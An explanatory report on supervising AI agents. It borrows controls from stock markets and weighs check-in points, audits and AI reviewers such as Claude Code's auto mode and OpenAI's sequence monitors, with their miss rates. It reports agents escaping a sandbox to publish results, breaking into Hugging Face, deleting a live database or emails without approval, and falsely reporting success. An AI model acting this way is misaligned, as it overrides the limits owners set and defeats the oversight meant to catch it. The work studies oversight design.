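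A kill switch lets a broker or exchange cancel a firm's waiting orders and block new ones. It limits further damage but does not undo trades the firm has already made.

Market-wide circuit breakers halt all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the day. The older thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, according to an SEC notice. The Flash Crash, a fall of about 9%, did not reach the lowest of these, but it would have triggered a 15-minute halt under today's rule.

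Price bands apply to individual companies' shares. For most large companies, exchanges prevent trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $25, nobody can trade the share below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Most smaller companies have 10% bands, and very cheap shares have wider ones.

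Prices reached a band and triggered the 15-second wait 97,195 times in 2025, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Only 10,763 of these waits, about one in nine, led to a five-minute pause, so a few seconds were usually enough to avoid one. The committee, which represents the exchanges, saw no need to change the bands. But it based this view on how often the bands were triggered, which doesn't show how much harm they prevented. The bands also limit only the speed of a fall, because the average they are set around moves with the price. A share can lose half its value in a day without a pause if it falls gradually.

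Trading at night needs different rules because fewer people take part. Two exchanges were due to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the overnight price bands are generally 20% from the day's closing or early-evening prices, and reaching one does not automatically pause trading. An exchange can still halt a share, and the halt lasts for the rest of the night session, so trading resumes when more buyers and sellers are present.

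The speed bump, a deliberate delay before an action takes effect, has a different purpose at IEX, a US stock exchange. IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. People take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, roughly 700 times as long, so the delay doesn't give anyone time to think.

IEX's speed bump protects resting orders, which wait on the exchange for someone to trade against them. Suppose an investor has an order at IEX to buy a share halfway between the market's best buying and selling prices, and that halfway point is currently $10.01. The price drops on another exchange, and the halfway point falls to $9.99. A fast trader who sees this before IEX does could sell to the investor at $10.01, two cents too high. IEX delays the trader's order but not the price data it uses to update the investor's order, so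 it can move that order to $9.99 before the trader's arrives.

### Do halts calm markets?

The best recent evidence for US halts comes from March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 9 March, the S&P 500 fell to the 7% threshold less than five minutes after trading began (Morris, 2020, *Wall Street circuit breakers*). The resulting market-wide halt was the first since 1997, according to Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* Further halts followed on 12, 16 and 18 March.

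After each halt, the market reopened and traded for the rest of the day without its loss reaching 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. But they did not end the decline, and the index closed 9.5% down on 12 March and 12% down on 16 March. The US central bank was also taking emergency measures that month, so the calmer trading that came later cannot be credited to the halts alone.

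China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both limits on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January it did so again within half an hour of the opening, after only about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

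The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts, making a halt more likely. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The US market has to fall another six points after its first halt to trigger a second.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could happen even if nobody panics. In its model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. In ordinary trading, the optimists can reduce their borrowing gradually as prices fall. A halt would leave them in debt and unable to sell, so they cut their holdings before it arrives. The only buyers are the pessimists, who pay less, so the price falls towards the threshold. A circuit breaker can therefore narrow the range of prices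 over a day while making prices more volatile near the threshold.

This result describes a simplified market, and measured effects are less consistent. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached their upper daily limit, but found only weak signs of this near the lower limit. The US halts of March 2020 are a poor test of the idea because three of the four came within minutes of the opening, when traders had had little time to rush to trade before a halt.

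The evidence supports trading halts that have thresholds set some distance apart and a clear way to restart. But stopping may not always be safe, since China's trading-halt rule may have hastened the falls it was meant to contain.

### Market controls for AI agents

An online shop could adapt most of these controls for its agents.

| Market control | Equivalent for a shop's agents |
|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Software refuses any refund that would take the agents' combined total over a daily limit |
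| Price band | Software refuses any new price too far from the last one the owner approved |
| Market-wide halt | Software stops every agent if refunds come unusually fast |
| Kill switch | The owner can cancel waiting actions and withdraw the agents' passwords |
| IEX's delay | Software holds an order for two seconds while it checks the latest stock count |

The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that went in. A similar check would suit agents well. If 20 customers have asked for refunds and the agents have issued 60, software can detect the error without judging whether any single refund was fair. The check would miss an agent that grants every unjustified request, and it is useless for work such as research, which has no expected number of actions.

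A price band would catch the agent that prices £40 shoes at £4, because £4 is 90% below the approved price. The owner should measure every change from a price that a person approved, rather than from a moving average as stock exchanges do. If an agent may cut the price by up to 20% from the previous day's price, it can bring £40 shoes down to about £4.30 in ten days without breaking the rule.

The threshold for an automatic stop has to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose a large shop issues an average of 20 refunds an hour, day and night, worth £40 each, and customers ask for them independently. If software stops the agents whenever refunds reach 30 in an hour, chance alone will trigger a stop about once every two days. If the threshold is 40, this will happen only about once every two years. The higher threshold causes fewer false stops, but it lets a faulty agent issue ten more wrong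 refunds, worth £400, before it is stopped.

Real refunds are less regular. A faulty batch of shoes could bring 40 justified requests in an hour, and a halt would then withhold money owed to customers. The owner could have software hold the refunds while agents continue to answer customers.

An hourly threshold can also miss a slow error. If a fault adds five wrong refunds an hour, the hourly total will reach 40 only about once in 12 days, and by then the shop will have lost about £58,000. A second limit of 560 refunds a day, against a normal 480, would usually catch the fault on its first full day. Chance alone would trigger it less than once in ten years. Software can easily track both a short and a long measure, and the owner doesn't have to do anything until one of them reaches its limit.

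An email can't be unsent, but holding an agent's emails for an hour before they go out gives a person time to intervene, which IEX's delay does not. The hold works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Suppose an agent queues 100 wrong emails an hour and the owner finds out after three hours. The first 200 have gone out, but the owner can still cancel the last 100. With a four-hour hold, the owner could cancel all 300. If nobody looks until the next day, those 300 emails go out late under either hold.

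A delay too short for people to use, like IEX's, makes sense where the danger is out-of-date information, such as an old inventory count. The owner should base the length of a delay on who or what will use the time.

Owners need to make sure that a stop works. A story on NexusFi, a trading forum, describes a program that tried to sell 14 contracts during an emergency shutdown. The exchange rejected the order because it had paused the market, but the program shut down anyway, leaving the contracts unsold. Its owner avoided a loss of about $2,000 only because another order happened to go through. This is an anecdote, but the same mistake is easy to make with agents. An owner who presses "stop" needs to know which emails are still waiting to go out, which other agents hold the same passwords, and whether the stop has reached them all.

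AI agents could conceivably show a magnet effect too. If 40 agents share one daily refund limit and can see it has nearly run out, an agent trained to finish its tasks might issue refunds early, before the others use up the rest. Traders hurry because a halt can cost them money, but an agent usually loses nothing by waiting, so the effect may be weak or absent. If it did appear, the owner could give each agent its own share of the limit.

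### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial controls depend on prices. Everyone who trades a share sees roughly the same price, and a fall of 7% means the same thing to all of them. A refund total can serve a similar purpose because software can calculate it. There is no such number for a legal argument or a new piece of software. Counting words or edited files would be a poor measure of the work's quality, so an agent that gives bad advice could stay within every limit.

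Markets also have places where someone can stop trading. Even so, the 17 exchanges covered by the US price bands had to adopt a common plan, which the SEC approved on trial in 2012 and permanently only in 2019. A company's agents may send email, buy advertising and change files on services that belong to other firms. The company can create a single place to stop them by making every action pass through software it controls, but this fails if an agent finds another way out, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

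*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests that AI agents could deal with one another in controlled markets that have circuit breakers. This would give agents the central venue they lack, and perhaps common prices. It is still only a proposal, and it would not cover what agents do outside the market, such as deleting a customer's files.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms is closer to practice, and it resembles a circuit breaker because staff must pause the agents if they are still in doubt. But a person still has to act, whereas the futures exchange's software stopped trading automatically in 2010. For agents, it seems sensible to have software make the first, limited stop, such as holding refunds, and have a person decide whether to stop everything else.

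Restarting agents is harder than reopening a market. An exchange can collect orders during a halt and reopen at a price that matches buyers with sellers, even if nobody knows why the price fell. If the shop's agents misread an instruction and the software halts them for 15 minutes, they will misread it again when they restart. Buyers arrived during the pause in the Flash Crash, but nobody else arrives to correct the agents while they are stopped. Even repairs may not be enough, as OpenAI found when it resumed its tests in July.

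Actions taken before a halt are also harder for a shop to undo than for an exchange. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges could cancel thousands of trades because they had authority over both sides of each one. A shop has no such authority over a customer who has read a confidential email, so it should rely less on stopping its AI agents quickly and more on checking their output before release.

Simultaneous stops could also be dangerous. If ten thousand shops use agents built on the same model, and each shop's software halts them after the same fault, customers everywhere could lose help at once. This would resemble the private pauses of 2010, when each firm protected itself and many sellers could not find buyers. A shop can prepare by deciding which services must continue during a halt and keeping enough staff, or a simpler program, to run them.

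Restarts need similar preparation. Before the refund agents go back to work, someone should find out why the count rose, correct the instruction or data that caused it, and test the correction on a few refunds. If nobody is awake to do this at two in the morning, the shop could follow the overnight rule for shares and keep the refunds on hold until the day staff arrive.

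## Which review and check-in points still work?

Holding refunds until the day staff arrive helps only if the staff can tell good refunds from bad. For most AI agents, the best check-in points come just before irreversible or out-of-scope steps, if software identifies those steps. Requiring approval for every action works badly because people stop reading the requests. Random audits find common faults well but will almost always miss a single disastrous action.

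### A test for check-in points

A useful check-in point meets four conditions. It comes while someone can still prevent or undo the harm. The reviewer can understand the matter in the time given. The reviewer's refusal changes what happens. The agent is not the only one deciding what the reviewer sees.

Suppose the online shop's agent wants to email a discount code to 5,000 customers. If the owner sees the email only after it has gone out, the check comes too late to stop it. If the email is one of 200 requests that morning, the owner will probably not read it properly. If the agent has already posted the code on the shop's website, refusing the email changes little. If the owner sees only the agent's summary, "sends the agreed discount", they cannot tell that the code takes off 50% instead of 5%.

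A check-in point that fails any of these conditions will catch few errors, so under the referral rule it is worth little. It can also create a false record. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study of a fintech startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main program. In 71 of 263 cases, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

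| Check-in point | Before the harm? | Understandable in time? | Does a refusal matter? | Independent of the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Yes | Rarely, if there are many | Yes | Partly |
| Approval of a plan | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the agent follows the new plan | No, if the agent writes the plan |
| Approval of irreversible or out-of-scope steps | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, if software picks the steps |
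| Escalation by the agent | Yes, if it asks in time | Usually | Yes | No |
| Live interruption | Sometimes | Only if the agent is slow | For the remaining work | Partly |
| Random audit | For later actions | Yes | For later actions | Yes, if software picks the sample |
| Review afterwards | Only if the work has not taken effect | Depends on its size | Only if the work has not taken effect | Yes, if the reviewer uses the log |

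### How people supervise agents in practice

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, experienced users were less likely to approve actions one by one. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

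Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more relaxed about approval from the start. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their cause. These were the most common reasons:

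| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
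| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If the same share applies to experienced users, they corrected the agent in about three turns out of 100. The study does not measure how many turns needed correcting, so we can't tell whether three was enough.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% involved a person in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving each step is impractical when there are many.

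Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In tests of the method, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. The researchers also sampled actions individually, so they cannot tell whether several reversible actions together did something irreversible. All the data come from one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude Code is mostly used for programming, where people can test the results. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

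Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells Claude Code and would benefit if regulators agreed, but independent evidence also suggests that people approve many actions without looking closely.

### Approving every action

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% said so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

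Careful code review is a poor substitute for checking an agent's actions. The agent might open a file of passwords while fixing a bug, and the finished code would not show it.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without looking closely. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make them more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The volunteers were describing their own habits, and the researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

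Even an attentive reviewer may lack the context to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may not be in the action itself. Suppose the shop's agent saves a customer list to a folder and, an hour later, asks to make the folder public so that a designer can collect some pictures. The request seems reasonable, so the owner approves it, which also makes the customer list public.

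Sometimes a reviewer has the necessary information but can easily miss it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists a case in which an agent filled in a folder's location incorrectly and ran a delete command on the user's home folder. If the agent had asked the user to approve that exact command, the user could have prevented the deletion only by noticing the wrong location.

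Approving every action still makes sense for short or unfamiliar jobs with few requests. Showing the reviewer something concrete may also help. In the survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review.

### Approving a plan

Before an agent starts, it can write a plan for its owner to approve. A page of planned steps is much quicker to read than hundreds of requests for approval, and changing it takes almost no work.

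For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers put a lot of effort into planning. They drafted plans with the agent, split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. They hoped this would leave less to review and repair later.

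Several developers then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and the result: "I don't care what it does in between." This is risky because agents often abandon parts of their plans. Another developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent could make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the same project.

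Plan approval works better as a test of whether the agent has understood the task. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misread the task or was heading off course, a reason that 65% of them gave. Some 54% had stepped in because its method was mistaken or needlessly complex, and 51% because its changes went beyond the request. Only 34% cited risky or destructive commands. A plan can reveal the first two problems before the agent does any work. If the shop's payments fail because of an expired password and the agent plans to rebuild the payment page, the owner can correct it in a sentence.

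The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) made plans more revealing in several ways. Some had the agent interview them about missing details. Others compared the views of several agents, since disagreement could expose a weak assumption. They also listed what the agent should not try to do, and kept the plan visible to it throughout the job.

Moltke's reason for avoiding detailed orders applies here. The steps of a plan may sensibly change once the agent has looked at the files, so the owner should spend more time on the purpose and limits than on the order of the steps. Software can check some of those limits. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes a system that lists the files in a project folder before and after each block of work. Comparing the lists can reveal an unexpected file even if the agent doesn't mention it, but not an email the agent sent.

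### Approving irreversible and out-of-scope steps

If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible and only those need approval, a reviewer has to approve about eight of every 1,000 actions. At three minutes each, this takes 24 minutes. Approving all 1,000 at the same pace would take 50 hours.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Someone buying museum tickets can change the plan so that the agent uses the museum's own website, take over the browser if the agent gets stuck, and approve the purchase before it pays. The payment check can meet all four conditions. The money has not yet been spent, the buyer can read the date and price on the museum's page, and refusing stops the purchase. If the program halts before every payment, the agent also does not choose whether to ask.

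A halt should not depend on the agent's memory. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes how OpenClaw, an AI agent, deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta without her approval. She believed the agent had lost her instruction to wait when it summarised their conversation. A rule in the email software requiring her approval would have remained in force. In another case, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. If the database had been locked, the agent would have needed someone to unlock it first.

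Software can halt only the steps it recognises. If an agent has a separate tool for deleting emails, software can hold each deletion for approval. If the agent can type any command into the computer, the software may register only that the agent ran a command. The owner then has to approve all such commands or remove the agent's ability to run them.

Small irreversible steps also add up. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (fully irreversible, such as authorising the release of a weapon). When the total reaches a limit, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue.

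The shop could score a refund at 0.1 and a customer email at 0.05, and set a limit of 2. Software would then stop the agent after 20 refunds, or after ten refunds and 20 emails. The shop would need to choose the scores carefully, because an email telling customers that a shoe is unsafe matters far more than a newsletter.

The owner must also place the check early enough. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) warns that an early irreversible action can limit every later choice. If the agent signs a contract with a new supplier on Monday, it is too late to ask on Friday for approval of the first payment.

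### Can an agent judge when to ask?

Escalation works only if the agent recognises that it needs help, which takes the same judgement that the check-in is supposed to test. If the agent has completely misunderstood the task, it may see nothing to ask about.

Plenty of evidence supports this objection. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which an instruction changed from archiving certain items to mass deletion. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the irreversible deletion without asking and reported success. In another test, a $5 million transfer failed only because the account held too little money.

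*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found that agents working in business software almost always reported success, whether they had done the job properly or not. A mistake in their code usually produced an error message, but breaking a business policy produced none. One agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards must be kept in a fridge. It didn't know it had made the rule up, so it had no reason to ask about it.

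Agents can also ask too many questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with missing information and measures what share of their questions are relevant and what share of the gaps those questions cover. If a task has four gaps, an agent that asks 50 questions to cover them all gets a perfect score for coverage, but only 8% of its questions are relevant. Asking a single good question gives perfect relevance but covers only a quarter of the gaps. In April 2026, no model scored consistently high on both measures.

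Owners cannot tell from a model's size or family how readily it will escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the escalation thresholds of two related OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, differed by 38 percentage points. But researchers could adjust the thresholds. When they told models what errors and reviews would cost and gave them more time to reason, the models made nearly the best possible decisions about when to escalate. Further training improved those decisions again. The tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions with known costs, so these methods may work less well on a week-long programming job.

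The objection therefore rules out relying on escalation alone, but escalation can still catch problems that nothing else would. *DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes asking for permission, as in "May I permanently delete this file?", from asking for a missing fact, as in "Which of the two final reports do you mean?" Software can use a fixed rule to require permission, without relying on the agent's judgement. But noticing that there are two final reports takes some understanding of the task, so no simple rule can replace the agent there.

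Only 11% of Claude's stops in Anthropic's study were requests for approval. Even if software handled all of these, the agent would still have to recognise for itself when to make most of the other stops. Claude appears to have some ability to do this, since it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If an agent spots 70 out of 100 ambiguous instructions, the owner can clarify those 70 but needs other checks for the other 30.

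### Watching the agent or reviewing its work

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did more than glance at the output, probably in part because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. People may also overestimate how closely they watch. In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 users could describe paying less attention to an AI system but did not necessarily notice this as it happened.

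An agent's written reasoning is of limited help to the person monitoring it. Several people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. Mitchell and colleagues add that it may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, so the person monitoring should pay more attention to the actions than to the reasoning.

Live interruption works best when an agent spends many minutes going in the wrong direction, but it does not protect against a payment that takes one second. Stopping the agent avoids the rest of the wasted work, although one developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track and had to be restarted with a new prompt.

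Reviewing an agent's finished work can still prevent harm if the work has not yet taken effect. For example, a developer can catch mistakes in an agent's code before it goes online. The owner can allow more reviews like this by having the agent work on a copy of the shop and write emails as drafts.

The drawback is that reviewers have to understand work they didn't do. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he spent quite a while working out the agent's code just to change something as small as a font size. Others said they had to reread everything after each fix they asked for, because the agent might have made other changes.

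A review can still limit the damage after an action has taken effect. If the log shows that the agent opened a file of passwords, the owner can change them before anyone misuses them. But only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

### What random audits can find

In a random audit, software picks some of the agent's past actions and a person checks them carefully. If a fault affects a share f of all actions, the chance that n checks include at least one faulty action is

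1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of actions are faulty, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one faulty action is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The same number of checks has a 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3%, chance of including a single bad action among 10,000.

| How common the fault is | Chance that 300 random checks include it |
|---|---|
| 1 action in 100 | 95% |
| 1 action in 1,000 | 26% |
| A single action among 10,000 | 3% |

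These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer misses one in five, the chance of finding the 1% fault falls to about 91%.

If a reviewer checks 300 of an agent's 10,000 actions at random and finds no faults, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% are faulty, but there could still be almost 100 bad actions. At two minutes per action, this audit takes ten hours. If only one of the 10,000 actions is bad, the reviewer would have to check 9,500 to have a 95% chance of including it, which would take about 317 hours.

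The owner can get more from the same effort by auditing risky kinds of work separately. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions are refunds, and ten of those refunds are wrong. A random audit of 300 actions has only about a 26% chance of including a wrong refund. Checking 30 randomly chosen refunds instead raises the chance to about 98% with a tenth of the work.

An audit comes too late for the actions it examines, but it can protect later ones if someone promptly corrects the cause of any fault it finds. If the owner audits once a month, a fault that starts just after one audit will run for a month before anyone can find it.

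### Deciding beforehand

An audit that checks actions one at a time can miss a harmful pattern. Baum and colleagues return to the research group head whose agent handles her email. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so most of the requests it declines are theirs. She cares a great deal about supervision and would object at once if she saw the pattern, but she might have approved each refusal on its own.

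Baum and colleagues call their answer anticipatory oversight. Before the agent acts, the research head gives it written terms, including when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she reviews its conduct as a whole and revises the terms, in this case by adding that students' requests come first.

The case for anticipatory oversight is that one sentence written beforehand can improve hundreds of decisions, while a person approving them one by one would have to make hundreds of separate judgements and might still miss the pattern. Like Lythgoe's iterative command, it relies on regular reports. It does not replace other check-in points, since the written terms also determine when the agent has to stop and ask.

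It also takes sustained attention, because the research head has to read about patterns in the agent's work, think about what she wants and keep the terms up to date. Baum and colleagues accept that someone without the time or support for this will fail at it, even with well-designed software. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not tested whether people supervise agents better this way.

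They also take seriously the objection that anticipatory oversight could create an illusion of control. A company might have impressive rules and regular inspections that have no effect on its agents. One way to test this is to change a rule and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the research head gives students priority and the agent turns away just as many of them the following week, her rules are not controlling it.

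## Can AI reviewers replace scarce human attention?

If people have too little time to check what AI agents do, they could use an AI reviewer, which is an AI system that checks another agent's actions and blocks or flags some of them. The argument for using one is that it can read everything, keep up with the agent and pass only the exceptions to a person.

AI reviewers are appealing because they can reduce how often an agent needs a person's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can affect. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval, but a separate AI agent reviewed them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found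 a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

A reviewer that approved everything would interrupt people even less, so a reviewer's value depends on what it catches. In tests on invented cases, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of the risky actions that an overeager agent attempted without being asked. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

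### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent has a similar reviewer, called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review, since reading changes nothing and the user can undo the edits. The reviewer checks everything else, including most commands and web requests.

The reviewer works from the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. A fast first stage either allows an action or flags it, and leans towards flagging. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about it and may allow it. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

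Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

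In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Suppose the shop owner tells an agent to "tidy up the customer list" and the agent deletes everyone who hasn't bought anything for a year. The reviewer can identify this as a mass deletion but may treat the owner's vague request as permission.

Anthropic says that auto mode can't simply replace careful human review where the stakes are high, but a later experiment suggests that most human review isn't careful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%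 after 50 requests.

Using auto mode and the human testers together would have helped surprisingly little. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so together they would have stopped 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not harm their own files, so they may have been less careful than an owner protecting a real shop. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The gap is still too large to dismiss. However, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

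The miss rate also depends heavily on the work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test in which agents received deliberately ambiguous instructions, and 81% of the actions that exceeded their authority went ahead. This second-hand account of a small test designed to be difficult is weak evidence about ordinary use, though it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the reviewer has most trouble working out what the user agreed to.

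### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

A reviewer that looks at one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions called for public posting, so the model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met such obstacles.

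After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or OpenAI. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. But OpenAI published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many bad actions the monitor missed or how often it interrupted harmless work. OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt less.

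A good monitor helps only in the parts of a company it covers. On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test those agents came from.

Extending monitoring to more AI work takes time and computing power. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring. In September, it began monitoring all work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers, at what the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

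### A million actions a day

Even an accurate reviewer can create a lot of work for people when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. An AI reviewer misses 10% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

The AI reviewer catches 90 of the 100 harmful actions. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000 false alarms. Reading those at two minutes each takes about 167 hours a day, which requires 21 people working eight hours each.

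That still saves a lot of time, because reading all 1,000,000 actions at the same pace would take more than 33,000 hours. But only about one alarm in 57 is real, and people who read that many false alarms are likely to develop approval fatigue. If they approve half of the 90 harmful actions the reviewer caught, 55 harmful actions will get through instead of 10.

Safer agents would not fix this. If the number of harmful actions fell from 100 to ten, there would still be about 5,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 560 would be real.

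The company can adjust how readily the reviewer raises an alarm. Auto mode's published error rates illustrate the choice, but they come from different work and may not apply to this company.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed per day | False alarms per day | Hours to read the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 10 | 5,000 | 167 |
| Auto mode's first stage alone | 7 | 85,000 | 2,833 |
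| Auto mode's two stages | 17 | 4,000 | 133 |

The second stage saves people 2,700 hours of reading a day but lets about ten additional harmful actions through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those ten actions would do.

At $8 a minute for a reader's attention, as in the earlier example, checking an alarm costs $16. If one alarm in 57 is real, checking them is worthwhile only if the average harmful action would cost more than about $900. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) use a rule much like the referral rule for an AI code reviewer, but also count the likely damage from a false alarm. They chose to miss some faults so that the reviewer's warnings would usually be right, because developers stop using a tool that often wastes their time.

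Auto mode sends a blocked action back to the agent instead of to a person, so most false alarms lead to one more attempt by the agent and take no human time. In OpenAI's sample, three refusals in seven reached the user. At that rate, people in the example would see about 2,200 alarms a day, which would take 73 hours to read. They would also learn less about what their agents had tried to do.

### Shared blind spots

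An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If both classify an old password as safe to publish, the reviewer will approve the agent's decision to publish it. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it.

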